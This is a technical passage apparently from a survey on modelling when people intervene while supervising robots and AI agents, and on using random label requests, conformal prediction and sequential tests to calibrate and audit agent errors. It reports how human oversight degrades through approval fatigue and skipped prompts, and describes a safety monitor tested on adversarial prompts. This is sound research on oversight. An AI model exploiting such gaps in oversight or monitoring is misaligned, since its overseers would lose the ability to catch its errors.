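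What the person would do and what they expect the robot to do are both unknown, so *MILE* trains two neural networks together, one to estimate the right action and one to estimate the person's expectation. Training penalises the networks for giving a low probability to what the person did at each step, including when they did nothing. Steps without an intervention therefore also provide evidence, but they don't count as definite approval.

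Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a real arm as it fitted an eight-sided block through a matching hole. They intervened 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicted no intervention, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. But c has no natural unit, and the researchers set it to values from 3 to 150 in different tasks, so engineers can't copy a value from one robot to another.

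The model also assumes that the person decides whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action, which is realistic for a moving arm. In that case p depends on how the situation looks, and the log records much of that. When a coding agent shows a command and waits for approval, however, the user can respond to the error itself.

### Why people step in late

The intervention model in *MILE* uses only the current state, but people sometimes wait to see whether a robot will recover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives three reasons for late interventions: the person may be distracted, small errors may become visible only as they accumulate, and people may trust a better policy to correct its own minor mistakes.

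They assume that a person intervenes once the errors over a recent window of steps add up to more than some tolerance. Suppose a car drifts with an error of 0.1 per step, and the window is 30 steps. A person whose tolerance is 1 intervenes on the 11th step, and a person whose tolerance is 2 intervenes on the 21st. If the error is only 0.03 per step, it never adds up to 1 within the window, so neither person ever intervenes. Small, steady errors would then go unlabeled however long the drive lasts.

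Delays arose naturally when people supervised simulated cars in this study. Some failed to react, some waited for the car to recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. Afterwards, they rated each delay on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had happened or become unavoidable. A policy trained with these ratings crashed or left the road on 34% of simulated highway drives, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. When the researchers replaced the ratings with delay levels they had planned in advance, the rate was 58%. The method also learned from extra drives without a supervisor, and without those drives the rate was 50%. Even so, people's ratings of their own delays seem informative.

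People may intervene less often over time both because the policy makes fewer errors and because, as they come to trust it, they let more of those errors pass. We can't tell from the falling intervention rate alone how much of the drop comes from each.

### Users of web agents have different habits

Robot studies usually involve a few people who have agreed to watch closely. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they used an agent that operates websites. Each person completed ten standard tasks, such as finding a round-trip flight within a budget, and ten of their own. The researchers described each person's habits with four measures:

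- *Frequency* is the number of interventions divided by the total number of actions.
- *Intensity* is the number of human actions divided by the number of agent actions.
- *Position* is how far through the task the human actions come, on average.
- *Handback rate* is the share of interventions after which the agent acts again.

Suppose a person takes actions 4, 5, 9 and 10 of a ten-action task. That is two interventions, so the frequency is 0.2. The intensity is 4/6, or 0.67, and the average position is 0.7. The agent acted again after the first intervention but not the second, so the handback rate is 50%.

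The researchers sorted the participants into four groups. "Hands-on" users intervened often and traded control back and forth. "Collaborative" users intervened selectively, earlier in the task, and consistently gave control back. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened, and the researchers left them out of the prediction experiments because their data contained no interventions. The boundaries between these groups are uncertain because the study had only 20 participants. But the hands-off group is important for calibration, because weighting can't make up for users who never give a label.

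People also intervened for reasons other than errors. Some took over when a page had a complicated menu or a CAPTCHA. Others hadn't mentioned a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choose a different one. In those cases the label was correct for that user, but the instruction didn't contain enough information to predict it.

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict interventions from the history, the current page and the agent's proposed action. They report that this training raised accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points. The best trained model was right 85.3% of the time, but a rule that always predicted "no intervention" would have been equally accurate, because most steps had no intervention. The model's F1 score for interventions, which combines the two measures in the earlier table and has a maximum of 1, was 0.30. Always predicting an intervention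 would have scored 0.26. Predicting the exact moment of an intervention is therefore difficult even with the full context, though a model that fails at this could still estimate p well on average.

### Disagreement about when to interrupt a coding agent

Some of that difficulty may come from differences between people. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three trained annotators the same instructions and the same record of a coding agent fixing a bug in 56 actions. Each marked the actions at which someone should have told the agent to pause, reconsider or clarify.

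They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. That alone isn't surprising, because random marks at those rates would produce only 0.23 such actions on average. Krippendorff's alpha is better evidence of how little they agreed. It was 0.047, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The closest pair marked three of the same actions, when chance would give about one, and another pair had none in common.

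One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again after a clearer explanation. The study covers a single run, so it can't establish how much people disagree in general. The annotators were also reviewing a finished record and had no work of their own at stake. But if real users differ this much, a model of p fitted to one attentive tester would be wrong for most others.

Developers' accounts suggest that they respond more to the direction of the work than to single commands. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Such answers can help engineers decide what to log, but engineers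 can't get p from them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study with 12 people, found that users often didn't notice when their oversight had lapsed.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

A system that asks for approval gets a response to every prompt, but the response may not reflect a careful check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But responses to the two kinds of prompt clearly need separate models.

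The company also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

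Anthropic published these figures to support a new default in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, so it had an interest in showing that manual review is weak. It reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no real project to protect, which may have made them less careful, although they knew they were being evaluated. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few.

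If the figures are roughly right, an approval is almost worthless as a label. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, people reject 13.6% of those, and they approve 97% of all commands. The chance that an approved command is dangerous is then 0.01 × 0.864/0.97, or 0.89%, barely lower than the 1% chance before review.

Fatigue also makes a single average rate misleading. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands late in long sessions and users reject five. An engineer who divides five by the overall rejection rate of 13.6% would estimate 37 dangerous commands. Dividing by the late-session rate of 5% gives the correct total.

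Requesting more labels can therefore make each one less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every request uses up reviewers' attention and pushes them towards approving without checking, so a guard that asks more often can be less safe. A robot or agent that asks on half of its steps, as some did in the earlier experiments, may get less careful answers from people than from a simulated expert.

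### Experience changes how people supervise

Many users stop seeing prompts because they have turned on automatic approval. In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

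People can also supervise the hardest work less. Among agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks also have more errors, the unlabelled steps contain more errors than the labelled ones, and the raw miss rate underestimates the true rate.

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about half of active command-line users had created rules that approve some commands in advance. Users can't reject a command at a prompt that never appears, so an engineer shouldn't assume that they judged such a command acceptable.

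### What to log

These studies suggest recording the following at every step, whether or not a label arrives.

| Variable | What to record |
|---|---|
| Progress | Change in distance to the goal, or in the number of passing tests, over several window lengths |
| History | Who controlled the previous step, and how long ago the last intervention was |
| Prompt | None, permission request, plan or question, and whether the person saw the action before it ran |
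| Session length | Steps and prompts so far |
| User | An identifier and the number of earlier sessions |
| Stakes | Whether the user can undo the action, and whether it affects critical code or fragile objects |
| Settings | Approval rules, and the versions of the policy and the product |

The log should record the policy version, because people intervene less often when the policy is better. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to pour coffee beans, people controlled 23.8% of training steps with a standard learning method and 10.7% with the method from *Q-OIL*. A model of p fitted under the first method would have been badly wrong under the second. A product change can have an even larger effect, since removing most permission prompts also removes most of the responses.

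The system should record each variable before the person responds. A variable such as "minutes until the task finished" would partly reflect the intervention that the model is supposed to predict.

### Fitting p

Logistic regression is a reasonable first model. It adds up the effects of the logged variables to predict the log-odds of a label, ln(p/(1 − p)). With the rates implied by the *Q-OIL* data, the model would be

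ln(p/(1 − p)) = −3.03 + 1.48 × stalled + u,

where "stalled" is 1 or 0 and u is an adjustment for the user. For a typical user, u is 0, and p is 4.6% when the robot is making progress and 17.5% when it has stalled. For a more active user with u = 1, these rise to 11.6% and 36.6%.

Many users will have too few interventions for a reliable estimate of u. Engineers can pull each user's estimate towards the average across users, with a stronger pull for users who have less data. The web-agent data support borrowing from other people in this way. The "takeover" group had only 11 intervention steps, and a model trained on the "hands-on" group predicted when the takeover group would intervene better than a model trained on the takeover group's own data.

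The model also has to distinguish the start of an intervention from its continuation. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of taking over at each step while the robot is in control, and then keeps control for 16 steps on average. Given who controlled the previous step, the first label in a takeover had a 2% chance of arriving and should count 50 times, while each later label had a chance of about 94% and should count only slightly more than once. About 24% of all steps receive a label, but setting p to 0.24 throughout would count every label about four times, giving far too much weight to situations that the person had steered the robot into.

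### Checking the fit

Engineers should check p on sessions that they didn't use for fitting. Splitting the data by step would put neighbouring moments from one session in both the fitting and test sets, making the model look better than it is. Among steps with a predicted p of about 5%, about 5% should have received labels. This is a better check than accuracy, which the web-agent results showed to be the wrong measure.

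We can also check whether the weighted labels add up to the right number of steps of each kind. Suppose a log has 10,000 steps with the two rates from *Q-OIL*.

| | Steps in the log | Labels | Steps represented, using one average p | Steps represented, using p by progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2,900 | 508 | 6,080 | 2,900 |
| Making progress | 7,100 | 327 | 3,920 | 7,100 |

Weights based on the average p fail this check because the weighted labels add up to twice as many stalled steps as there were. If the prediction sets miss on 20% of stalled steps and 6% of the others, the true miscoverage rate is 10.1%, but the estimate using the average p is 14.5%. Engineers can repeat the check for each user group, prompt type and session length.

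Multiplying every p by the same factor changes only the size of the threshold's steps, so errors in p are harmful only when they differ between easy and hard situations. Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier, so the 835 labels here are only about as informative as 585 equally weighted ones. If a few weights are extremely large, engineers can cap them, but the capped labels then represent too few steps.

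### Why a good fit can still be wrong

A model can pass both checks even when people respond to errors that the log doesn't show. As with the 1,000 identical steps in the previous section, p can be right for the steps overall but too low for misses and too high for hits.

Both checks compare labelled steps with unlabelled ones. But detecting this problem requires comparing labelled misses with unlabelled misses, and nobody knows which unlabelled steps were misses. Adding variables helps only if they capture what the person noticed.

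Engineers can get some of the missing evidence by planting harmless mistakes in a test session and counting how many of the mistakes people correct. Anthropic was able to calculate how many dangerous commands its testers missed because it had written the commands itself. The catch rate applies only to mistakes like the planted ones, so a rate for obviously dangerous commands would probably be too high for a subtle rounding error. A rate from paid testers also may not hold for users working on their own code.

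## Asking for labels at random to calibrate and to audit

Engineers don't need to estimate p if the system sets it. If the system requests a label with a fixed 5% chance at every step, labels are missing completely at random, so misses and hits are equally likely to be labeled. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical steps with 100 misses, volunteered labels put the miscoverage rate at 31%. Random requests would yield labels for about 5 misses and 45 hits, which puts the rate at about 10%, the correct value.

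The probability of requesting a label can vary between steps, as long as the system computes it from recorded information, logs it and keeps it above zero. If the system asked only when uncertain, the probability would be zero on every other step. A coding agent could request labels for a random 2% of its edits to familiar code and 10% of its edits to unfamiliar code, then count each label 50 times for familiar code and 10 times for unfamiliar code.

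### When people don't answer

The random draw determines which steps the system asks about, but people still decide whether to answer. Suppose the system requests 1,000 labels, 100 of them for misses. People answer 90% of the requests about hits, which take one click, but only 60% of those about misses, which require a correction. The system receives labels for 810 hits and 60 misses, so the miss rate appears to be 6.9% instead of 10%.

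Because refusals are recorded, we can bound the error in the estimate. If 50 requests bring 40 answers, including 4 misses, the miss rate among all 50 is between 8% and 28%, depending on the ten missing answers. If they bring 48 answers, again including 4 misses, the range is 8% to 12%. It is usually better to make a few requests and pass any unanswered ones to a second reviewer than to make many requests that people ignore.

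### Online conformal prediction with queries

Skalse and colleagues use random requests in an algorithm called online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ), which can either predict or ask for a label on each round, but not both. It works with any classifier that gives each possible label a probability. Its prediction includes every label whose probability is within a threshold m of the highest one, where m is between 0 and 1. If three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 includes only the first, 0.4 includes the first two, and 1 includes all three.

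The algorithm keeps a running total for each of a fixed list of thresholds, all starting at zero. Each round goes as follows.

1. With probability ε, ask for the label and make no prediction.
2. Otherwise, pick a threshold at random and output its prediction set. The chance of picking a threshold is proportional to exp(ηZ), where Z is its running total and η is a learning rate.
3. After a query, work out how every threshold would have done and update all the totals.

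A threshold's reward R is 1 − m(1 − β) if its set contains the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. The setting β, between 0 and 1, determines how much the reward falls as sets get larger. A query has a reward of 0. After a query, each threshold's total changes by 1 − (1 − R)/ε. The table shows this for the three-label example when the second label is correct, β is 0.75 and ε is 0.05.

| Threshold | Contains the label | Reward | Change in total |
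|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | −19 |
| 0.2 | no | 0 | −19 |
| 0.4 | yes | 0.90 | −1 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.85 | −2 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.80 | −3 |
| 1.0 | yes | 0.75 | −4 |

On a round without a query, every total goes up by 1. This leaves the chances of picking each threshold unchanged, so the algorithm learns only from queries. The added 1 makes the estimate unbiased. The threshold of 0.4 has a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 1, for an average of 0.90, which is its reward. Dividing R by ε on query rounds would also give an unbiased estimate, but the proof works only if no single change exceeds 1.

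The algorithm's *regret* is the difference between the total reward of the best single threshold, chosen in hindsight, and its own. Skalse and colleagues prove that over T rounds with |M| thresholds, the expected regret is at most

ln|M|/η + εT + ηT/ε.

The second term is the loss from asking instead of predicting, and the third is the loss from learning from few labels. A query rate of ε = T^(−1/3), with a suitable η, makes all three terms grow as T^(2/3).

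This also limits how often the sets can miss. The threshold m = 1 always contains the label and earns β, so the best threshold averages at least β per round. A round earns at most 1, and only if it produces a set that contains the label. The share of such rounds must therefore be at least β minus the regret per round, which gives

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln|M|) + 1)/T^(1/3).

Queries count as misses here. With six thresholds and β = 0.9, the guarantee is weak for short deployments.

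| Rounds | Query rate | Expected queries | Guaranteed average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 53% |
| 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 86% |

These are again averages over many runs. In a single run of a million rounds, coverage could fall 12 percentage points short of β at 95% confidence, compared with less than 4 points on average. The proof also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance. That sequence can be hostile, but the proof doesn't cover a user who rewrites each prompt after seeing how the system handled the last one.

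A system that needs only a coverage guarantee could instead use the same random queries to drive intermittent quantile tracking, since on a query round it can also check whether the set it would have output contains the label. Over 8,000 rounds with γ = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the average miscoverage of those sets would be within about 0.4 percentage points of the target. OCPQ's bound also covers the reward, which penalises unnecessarily high thresholds.

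In practice, OCPQ's coverage is often well above its bound, and its sets are larger than they need to be. An adaptive version estimates past coverage from the queries and adjusts β at the start of each period. Each new period is as long as all the earlier ones combined. If the target is 80% and coverage so far is 90%, β becomes 0.7 for the next period. The adaptive version brought coverage closer to the target in image-classification tests, especially on the harder datasets.

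### A test on unsafe prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested the basic algorithm as a safety monitor for a language model. A small classifier sorted each prompt into one of 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. They trained the classifier only on ordinary prompts. They then ran OCPQ on a stream of 8,584 ordinary prompts and another of 6,404 adversarial prompts, which people might use to disguise a harmful request. The classifier's accuracy on separate test prompts was 0.785 for ordinary ones and 0.591 for adversarial ones.

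OCPQ queried labels for about 4.9% of the ordinary stream (roughly 420 prompts) and 5.4% of the adversarial one (roughly 345). Coverage stayed above the theoretical bound on both, though the prediction sets were larger on the adversarial stream. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, coverage on that stream was 72.1%, compared with a guarantee of about 48%, and the sets contained 2.99 classes on average. With 8 thresholds, coverage was 77.6%, but the average set had 5.75 classes.

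The researchers also compared OCPQ with adaptive conformal inference, which received the label after every prediction and started with 2,141 calibration prompts. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the researchers found the gap surprisingly small given how few labels OCPQ used. Even so, a monitor may not be able to decide what to do from a set of three classes, since it can include both "safe" and a serious risk.

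### When to vary the request rate

Asking more often on difficult rounds can't improve the worst-case guarantee that Skalse and colleagues prove, although it might help a system learn faster. Their regret bound for varying query rates contains the sum of 1/q over all rounds, where q is the chance of asking on that round. For a given expected number of queries, this sum is smallest when q is constant. For example, two rounds with a 5% chance each contribute 20 + 20 = 40, while chances of 9% and 1% contribute about 111. The proof compares only upper bounds on regret, so a better analysis might still give a tighter bound for some varying rate.

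The result agrees with earlier work on *label-efficient prediction*, in which a forecaster combines advice from several experts and decides after each prediction whether to look at the outcome. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, note that asking at random at a fixed rate is optimal there in the worst case, but show that a varying rate can save many labels when one expert is clearly better than the others.

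Their forecaster predicts yes or no and is more likely to ask for a label the more the experts disagree. If x is the weighted share of experts who predict yes, it can ask with probability 4x(1 − x) + η/3, capped at 1. Ignoring the small constant η/3, it always asks when the experts are evenly split, but only about 36% of the time when x is 0.9 and 4% when x is 0.99. If the best expert keeps a steady lead, the number of labels grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so a deployment 100 times as long needs about 10 times as many labels. Calibration could benefit in the same way if one threshold stays clearly best, but perhaps not if the user's preferences keep changing.

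Varying the labelling rate can also make an estimate more precise. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes labelling cases with a higher probability where a model is uncertain and weighting the labels accordingly. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, derive the best rate for a limited budget of labels. If the system already predicts the average error well, this rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the error at each kind of step.

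Suppose a coding agent spends half its steps in familiar code, where its sets miss 2% of the time, and half in unfamiliar code, where they miss 30% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.46, so with an average request rate of 5%, the system should ask for labels on about 2.3% of familiar steps and 7.7% of unfamiliar ones. A constant rate would need about 28% more labels to reach the same precision.

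The gain depends on knowing where the errors are. If a system requests labels for only 0.5% of the steps it considers easy, a single unexpected miss among them counts 200 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that such extreme probabilities can make active sampling highly variable. Engineers can limit this by spending half the budget at a constant rate. With a 5% budget, every step then has at least a 2.5% chance of a request, so no label counts more than 40 times. For data streams, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a constant rate could compete with active querying. A constant rate is a sensible default until engineers have evidence that their uncertainty estimates predict errors.

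### How many labels an audit needs

Random labels also let engineers check how often the sets miss. Over 1,000 steps, a 5% request rate gives about 50 labels. If the miss rate e is 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or 4.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 18%. For a margin of error d, the number of labels needed is

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e)/d².

| Margin at a 10% miss rate | Labels | Steps at a 5% request rate |
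|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 138 | 2,800 |
| ±3 points | 384 | 7,700 |
| ±2 points | 864 | 17,300 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 | 69,100 |

Measuring rare errors takes many more labels. If none of 50 random checks finds a dangerous command, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the same confidence level. Engineers need about 3,000 checks with no dangerous commands to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

Engineers can use the same labels to calibrate and to audit, but the overall miss rate among those labels is then a poor test. Intermittent quantile tracking keeps adjusting the threshold until a tenth of the labelled steps are misses, so that rate looks right whatever the miss rate on the unlabelled steps.

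A simple remedy is to choose some of the labels at random and use them only for auditing. With 50 labels, engineers might use 30 to update the threshold and 20 to measure the result. If there are too few labels to split, they can update the threshold with all 50 and still use them to compare contexts, because a single threshold doesn't force each context to have the target miss rate.

### A test that allows continuous checking

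An engineer who recalculates a 95% confidence interval every day and reacts to the first bad one will raise far too many false alarms. With 100 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.4%. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, avoid this with a running bet like the earlier one against exchangeability, except that theirs is a bet on misses. The total W starts at 1 and changes after each label:

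W ← W × [1 + λ(err − b)].

Here b is the highest acceptable miss rate, and λ is the size of the bet, set before the outcome is known. With b = 0.1 and λ = 1, a miss multiplies the total by 1.9 and a hit multiplies it by 0.9. At a true miss rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the total doesn't grow on average. As before, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the engineer checks it. Steps that the random draw leaves unlabelled don't change the total.

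If the miss rate rises, the total reaches 20 after roughly the following number of labels.

| True miss rate | Labels before the alarm | Steps at a 5% request rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 500 |
| 20% | 68 | 1,400 |
| 15% | 446 | 8,900 |

Smaller bets detect small increases sooner but large ones later. The limit b should be higher than the calibration target, because a correctly calibrated threshold can have a true miss rate somewhat above that target. For a threshold set from 100 cases with a 10% target, Dubey and Huo use a limit of 17.5%, which has a 1.25% chance of being too low.

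Their monitor was built for question-answering services whose operators keep replacing the model or the documents it searches. Operators must choose each new version before collecting fresh calibration data for it, and the running total carries over from one version to the next. In tests that replayed a language model's answers, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. When the operator switched to a weaker model, the average miss rate stayed at 9.9% with fresh calibration but rose to 16.4% with the old model's scores. In their basic setting every question is labeled, so if only 5% were labeled, detection would take about 20 times as long.

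Xu and colleagues use a bet in the opposite direction, to show that the miss rate is acceptably low. Their system starts with the largest possible sets and shrinks them only as evidence accumulates that this is safe. With high probability, it never uses a setting with too high an error rate. But this guarantee assumes that all the cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so it wouldn't hold after a user changes their mind.

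### Finding the fault

Engineers can also split the results by context. Suppose an agent takes 9,000 steps in familiar code, with an 8% miss rate, and 1,000 in unfamiliar code, with a 28% miss rate. The engineers can collect only 500 labels. The table compares a constant request rate with one that is higher in unfamiliar code.

| | Constant 5% rate | 3.3% familiar, 20% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in familiar code | 450 | 300 |
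| Labels in unfamiliar code | 50 | 200 |
| Standard error, familiar | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error, unfamiliar | 6.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard error, overall | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |

The second plan halves the uncertainty where the problem is and barely affects the overall estimate, as long as the engineers weight each context by its share of steps. They should choose the contexts before seeing the results. If they run a separate sequential test in each of 20 contexts, raising the alarm level from 20 to 400 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

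Comparing random labels with volunteered ones can then help engineers find the cause of a problem.

| Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Random labels show too many misses, but volunteered labels look on target | Users label good results more often than bad ones, or the update counts silence as agreement |
| Random labels show too few misses, and users volunteer many corrections | Volunteered corrections have pushed the threshold too high |
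| The miss rate is right overall but far too high in one context | One threshold is serving contexts that need different ones |
| Misses rise suddenly after a new release | The threshold still reflects the old policy's errors |
| The miss rate is right on average, but misses come in runs | The threshold reacts too slowly, or its steps are so large that it overshoots |
| The miss rate is right, but the sets are very large | The policy or its nonconformity score is poor, and recalibration won't help |
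| People answer fewer requests in some contexts | Refusals may be biasing the audit |

These are starting points for an investigation, since two faults can occur together and partly cancel out.

### Combining random and volunteered labels

Engineers often have far more volunteered labels than random ones, and they can use the volunteered ones without knowing why people gave them. *Toward design-based inference for data integration* (Čiginas, Burakauskaitė and Kim, 2026) develops a method for official statistics that counts each volunteered response once and draws a random sample only from everyone else.

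Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 1,000 are misses, and users volunteer labels on 40% of misses and 10% of hits. This gives 400 labelled misses and 900 labelled hits, leaving 8,700 unlabelled steps that contain 600 misses. Labelling a random 5% of those steps gives 435 labels, including about 30 misses, each of which counts 20 times because only one step in 20 was sampled. The estimate is 400 + 30 × 20 = 1,000 misses, which is correct. The estimated miss rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 435 random labels drawn from all the steps. Without the volunteered labels, matching that precision would take about 85% more random labels.

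The method works even when the error itself prompts people to respond. In simulations of this by Čiginas and colleagues, its estimates stayed essentially unbiased, while methods that modelled who responded could be badly wrong. The system has to give users time to comment first, for example until the end of a session, and then sample randomly from the steps they left unlabelled. The volunteered labels must also be correct. If an engineer counts an interruption as a miss when the user just thought the agent was slow, the random sample won't correct the mistake.

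The same idea can correct the threshold update. A volunteered label gets a weight of 1, and a random label from a silent step gets a weight of 1/p, where p is now only the chance of a request. In the example, with α = 0.1, the volunteered labels raise the threshold by γ × (400 × 0.9 − 900 × 0.1) = 270γ. The random labels lower it by 20γ × (405 × 0.1 − 30 × 0.9) = 270γ. The two changes cancel, as they should at a 10% miss rate. Since each random label counts as much as 20 volunteered ones, γ has to be small to keep the threshold steady.

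Engineers can also use the volunteered labels to train a model that predicts misses on the silent steps. Hyllienmark and Strandell (2026), in *Model Assisted Data Integration*, add the volunteered misses, the model's predictions for all silent steps, and a correction based on the model's errors in the random sample. If users report mostly failures, the model might predict misses on 20% of silent steps, or 1,740. The random sample shows a rate of 6.9%, so the correction removes 1,140 and leaves the right answer of 600. A bad model can make the result less precise but can't bias it, as long as the engineers don't train the model on the random labels they use to correct it.

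*Prediction-powered inference* applies this correction to predictions from any source, including a language model that grades the agent's work. The estimate is the average of the grader's verdicts on all steps, plus the average difference between the true labels and the verdicts on the randomly labelled steps. Suppose the true miss rate is 10% and the grader is right on 95% of steps, with equal numbers of false alarms and overlooked misses. With many unlabelled steps to grade, a margin of 3 percentage points then takes about 213 labels, compared with 384 without a grader. If the grader is right on only 90% of steps, the same margin takes about 427 labels, more than without a grader. Giving the grader's verdicts less weight can avoid this increase.

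Newer versions work on data streams. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) describes tests that remain valid no matter when the engineer stops them, even if the predictor keeps learning during the test. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) develops an alarm for a rise in a model's average error since deployment. The alarm uses past results to adjust how much it relies on the grader.

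They tested it on a small language model that answered questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each time step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the acceptable limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, while a method that used only the true labels raised it at step 530. Better graders led to earlier alarms, at step 509 on average with the weakest of the five and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

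## Correcting volunteered feedback with a model of who responds

When a system can't request labels at random, or people answer too few of its requests, engineers have to correct the volunteered labels using assumptions about who gives them. Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 steps and users volunteer 1,000 labels.

| | Steps | Labels | Labelled misses | Miss rate among labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
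| Familiar code | 8,000 | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Unfamiliar code | 2,000 | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

With no assumptions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 4% to 94%, because the 9,000 steps that received no feedback could all be hits or all be misses.

### Weighting by an estimated p

Inverse-probability weighting also works with an estimated observation probability, p̂, from a model such as the logistic regression described earlier. The estimated miss rate is

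e = Σ(err/p̂) / Σ(1/p̂),

where both sums run over the labelled steps. In the example, p̂ is 5% in familiar code and 30% in unfamiliar code. The 100 misses in familiar code count 20 times each and the 300 in unfamiliar code count 3.3 times each, which gives 3,000 misses in 10,000 steps, or 30%.

This is correct if labels are missing at random given the log, every kind of step has some chance of a label, and p̂ is accurate. Qiao and colleagues tested what happens when p̂ is inaccurate, using their simulated system that receives only the outcome of the action it takes. With the correct probabilities, their weighted method kept coverage within about 2 percentage points of the target even for the worst-covered action. When they set all the action probabilities equal, coverage was 25 points off, the same as with no weights. On recommendation data from an online shop, weighting with the wrong probabilities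 was worse than not weighting, with coverage 23 points off instead of 2.5.

### Reweighting by topic

*Post-stratification* sorts steps into groups, takes the miss rate among the labels in each group, and averages these rates using the true group sizes:

e = Σ (n_c/N) · (y_c/m_c).

Here N is the number of steps, and group c has n_c steps, m_c labels and y_c labelled misses. For the coding agent, the formula gives 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30% again. The two results match exactly because weighting by each group's label rate, m_c/n_c, is the same calculation.

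Post-stratification assumes that within each group, the labelled steps are like the unlabelled ones. This is less plausible when the groups are broad, but narrow groups may contain few labels or none.

Pollsters rely on the same assumption when they weight responses by age or region. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that the assumption isn't credible for American election polls, which commonly have response rates below 2%. Donald Rubin, the statistician who popularised the term "missing at random", argued that recording more variables makes the assumption safer, since a richer record is more likely to capture whatever separates respondents from non-respondents. Dominitz and Manski reply that no general principle supports this, and that an extra variable can introduce a bias.

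Suppose half of an agent's users are talkative and, independently, half of its tasks are hard. Talkative users label 20% of steps and the others label 5%. The sets miss on 30% of steps in hard tasks and 10% in easy ones, so the miss rate is 20% both across all steps and among the labeled ones. Suppose also that a request is long whenever the user is talkative or the task is hard. If engineers group the steps by request length, their estimate falls to 18.3%, because among long requests the talkative users supply most of the labels but have easier tasks than the others. Engineers therefore need a reason to think that a particular extra variable will help, although extra variables often do.

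### Doubly and multiply robust estimators

A *doubly robust* estimator combines p̂ with a second model, which predicts the chance of a miss from the log. If μ̂ is that prediction, each step contributes

Z = μ̂ + (obs/p̂)(err − μ̂),

and the estimated miss rate is the average of Z over all steps. The PROBE method described earlier uses the same expression with a known p. When p is only an estimate, the expression also protects against errors in it. If the true values are p and μ, and labels are missing at random, the average error at a step is

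(μ̂ − μ)(p̂ − p)/p̂.

The doubly robust estimate's bias is zero if either model is right, and small if both are nearly right. Suppose the response probability p is 10%, the engineers estimate it as 12.5%, and the true miss rate is 10%. Dividing the weighted misses, Σ(err/p̂), by the number of steps gives 8%. If the second model predicts a miss rate of 12%, the doubly robust estimate is 10.4%. The earlier weighting formula divides by the sum of the weights instead, which cancels an error in p̂ only if the error is the same at every step.

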